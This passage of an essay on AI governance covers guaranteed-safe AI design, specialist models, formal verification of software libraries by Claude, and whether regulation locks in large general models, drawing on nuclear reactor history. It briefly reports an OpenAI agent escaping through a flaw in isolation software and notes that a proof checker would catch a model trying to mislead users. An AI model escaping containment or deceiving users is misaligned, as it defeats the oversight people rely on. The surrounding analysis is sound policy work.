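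*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes "foundational imprints", early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models. Examples include the leading developers' safety frameworks and the instructions that set whose orders a model puts first. Developers may pass such traits on to successor systems. For instance, if a company trains a new model partly on an old one's answers, the new model may refuse the same requests even after the rule behind the refusals has gone. Jedlička compares this to Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railways with different track widths. The idea is plausible for a model's behaviour, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how long any imprint lasts.

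### Systems that come with safety proofs

Some researchers want to design AI systems so that people can prove important facts about what they will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines such a system by four components:

- A policy, π, determines what the system does in response to what it observes.
- A world model, *m*, predicts what each action could lead to. Where the designers are unsure of the probabilities, it can give a range of them.
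- A safety specification, φ, gives the policy a score between 0 and 1 in that world model. The score could be the probability that nothing goes wrong.
- A verifier, *V*, calculates or estimates the score.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result, *V*(π, *m*), falls within a permitted range. Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a chemical plant, and the regulator requires at least a 99.9% chance that the pressure stays within limits for a year. The system qualifies if the verifier puts that chance between 99.92% and 99.98%, but not if it puts it between 95% and 100%, even though the system may be perfectly safe.

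To approve this system, a regulator would need engineers who could judge whether the world model resembled the actual plant. Someone with public authority would have to choose the specification and the 99.9% figure. The rules would also have to let a good proof replace some tests, and require a new proof when the plant changed. None of this is part of the usual testing of frontier models.

The world model is the hardest part. Engineers know a lot about pressure in pipes, but nobody can write down how millions of people will react to an assistant's advice. Proving things about large neural networks is also very difficult. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that were vastly smaller than today's leading models. Each network had 300 artificial neurons that could be on or off, which allows 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, so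 the researchers needed a method that avoided checking each one.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a method in which researchers would extract some of the algorithms a model had learned and turn them into ordinary code that they could verify, so they wouldn't have to prove anything about the large model itself. This would work for only part of what the model knows. A physicist, for example, can write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how she recognises her mother. Leaving the rest out could be useful, because the program could then do only the job it was made for.

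A regulator could approve that program by checking the code and the proof. But the regulator would need a rule that applies to the program people use, regardless of the size of the model that helped write it.

### Narrow and small systems

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing one large model with many specialised ones. "Judge" models would assess what each specialist does well, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable specialist. A specialist handles a narrower range of inputs, so testers have less to check, and fixing it doesn't damage the system's abilities in other subjects. Many of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company with a commercial interest in this approach. Part of their case rests on comparisons with markets, human minds and multicellular animals, which don't show that the approach works for AI.

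Regulators have experience with narrow AI systems. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, each for a stated purpose. For a narrow system, a regulator mainly needs to define that purpose, check that the system can't easily do much else, and let the developer update it without restarting the authorisation process.

Combining specialist models creates another problem, because two that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. With 1,000 models there are 499,500 possible pairs, too many to examine one by one. A regulator would have to approve the router and its limits as well as the specialists.

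Small general models mostly fall below the compute thresholds, so few legal requirements apply to them, but their developers also have no official way to show that the models are safe. A hospital that wants official assurance may choose a large model with a published risk report over a small one with no documentation. Developers of small models would need an affordable, voluntary test based on what a model can do. Small models would have to be able to fail the test, since some of them may be dangerous.

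### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement, with a computer checking every step. It is central to the plans for AI systems with safety guarantees, but until recently it was too slow for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a project with the start-up Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can't show that none remain. There are about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 38 million years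 to try them all.

The project turned existing fuzz tests into formal requirements, and Claude then had to prove that no input could make the program crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project covered 239 places where tests feed data into the libraries, for all inputs under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

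A separate program called Rocq checks these proofs, so people can trust them without having to trust Claude. This is much better than asking a model whether code is safe. If Claude makes a mistake or tries to mislead its users, Rocq should reject the proof.

But the proofs apply to a model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip, while most phones and servers use other kinds of chip. They also show only that the programs don't crash or misuse memory, not that they give the right answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof is only as good as its requirement and its model of the world. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the requirement and the model. They work for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about the method, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not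 Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

Claude has greatly reduced the work needed for one of the four components of a guaranteed safe system, the verifier. The project could take the other components from existing sources, because the fuzz tests supplied the requirement and RISC-V chips follow a published standard that defines what each instruction does. A general-purpose assistant has no equivalent requirement or standard.

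So far, formal verification seems to support the current approach more than compete with it. The industry has adopted the part of a rival practice that suits it. The proofs cover ordinary software, not Claude's own behavior. A large general-purpose model wrote them, and Anthropic wanted them partly because such models have become good at finding and exploiting bugs.

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that when AI speeds up work within an existing scientific framework, it makes that framework harder to abandon. The paper is about science in general, but its argument also applies to AI development. Each software library that Claude verifies is another reason to pay for Claude, which may make the current technical approach harder to leave.

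But accessories can become more important, as electricity did in American factories. Developers might begin by verifying the software that isolates their models, since an OpenAI agent escaped in September through a flaw in that kind of system. Verified isolation would be stronger, but it would still be a restraint on a finished model. It would be a larger change if companies used models mainly to write verified programs, then let those programs, rather than the models, run power grids or move money. A regulator could encourage this by accepting a proof in place of some tests.

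### Whether the rules follow the technology

One objection is that large general-purpose models lead because they perform best, and lawmakers have written rules for the technology that exists. The rules can't have caused that lead, because it came first. The Transformer dates from 2017, and companies had already committed billions of dollars to large models by October 2023, when the first American compute threshold appeared.

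Specialised models have also done worse than general ones in some comparisons that seem fair. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model using a large collection of financial documents. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 did better than it on several financial tasks.

The history of nuclear power also offers some support. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who point out that Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the basis of the world's nuclear industry. France sold the last of these reactors to Spain in 1967. American licensing rules can't explain a failure in Europe. Britain's next gas-cooled design had serious problems, and one plant begun in 1965 didn't produce electricity until 1983. In the United States, the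 gas-cooled Fort St. Vrain plant got a licence under the old rules and closed in 1989 after years of breakdowns.

Cowan would reply that performance at the time of the contest depends on earlier investment. European utilities compared their own reactors with an American one that the Navy had already paid to develop. GPT-4 likewise had far more money and computing power behind it than Bloomberg's model, so the result doesn't show which approach would win on equal terms. Schön and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which matched similar models with a fraction of the computation, as evidence that the industry's preference for size is a choice. But DeepSeek also builds large general-purpose language models, so it is weaker evidence that another approach would work than that companies can follow the current one with less computation.

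Light-water reactors' early lead probably owed little to licensing rules, but those rules later made it more expensive to try other designs. AI rules could also make alternatives more expensive to try, without changing which approaches lead today. The damage would appear only when a promising alternative arrived and its developer couldn't get it approved, or couldn't persuade investors that anyone would approve it.

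Two comparisons would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of performance. Researchers could fund an alternative and a general-purpose model at the same level for several years, then compare how quickly each improves. If the alternative still fell behind, performance would be the better explanation. They could also compare investment in alternatives in Europe, where the duties begin at a lower threshold, with investment in countries that have no such rules. A fall only in Europe would suggest that the rules were the cause. This second comparison would be imperfect because developers sell their models worldwide and often follow the strictest rules everywhere.

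The most direct evidence that interim rules fix one approach would be cases in which a developer met a reasonable safety goal but the regulator had no way to recognise it. The NRC's exemption requests record such cases. AI regulators could start a similar record by letting developers propose other ways to prove safety and publishing each request, the decision and how long it took. If almost nobody applied, the rules would probably not be blocking alternatives, unless developers had given up before asking.

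Part 53 will also let researchers test whether the old rules were a major obstacle. If they were, companies developing reactors other than light-water ones should now apply in larger numbers and get approved faster. But government subsidies and data centres' growing demand for electricity could have the same effect, so researchers will have to compare these applicants with companies building small light-water reactors, which benefit from the same money and demand but fitted the old rules much better.
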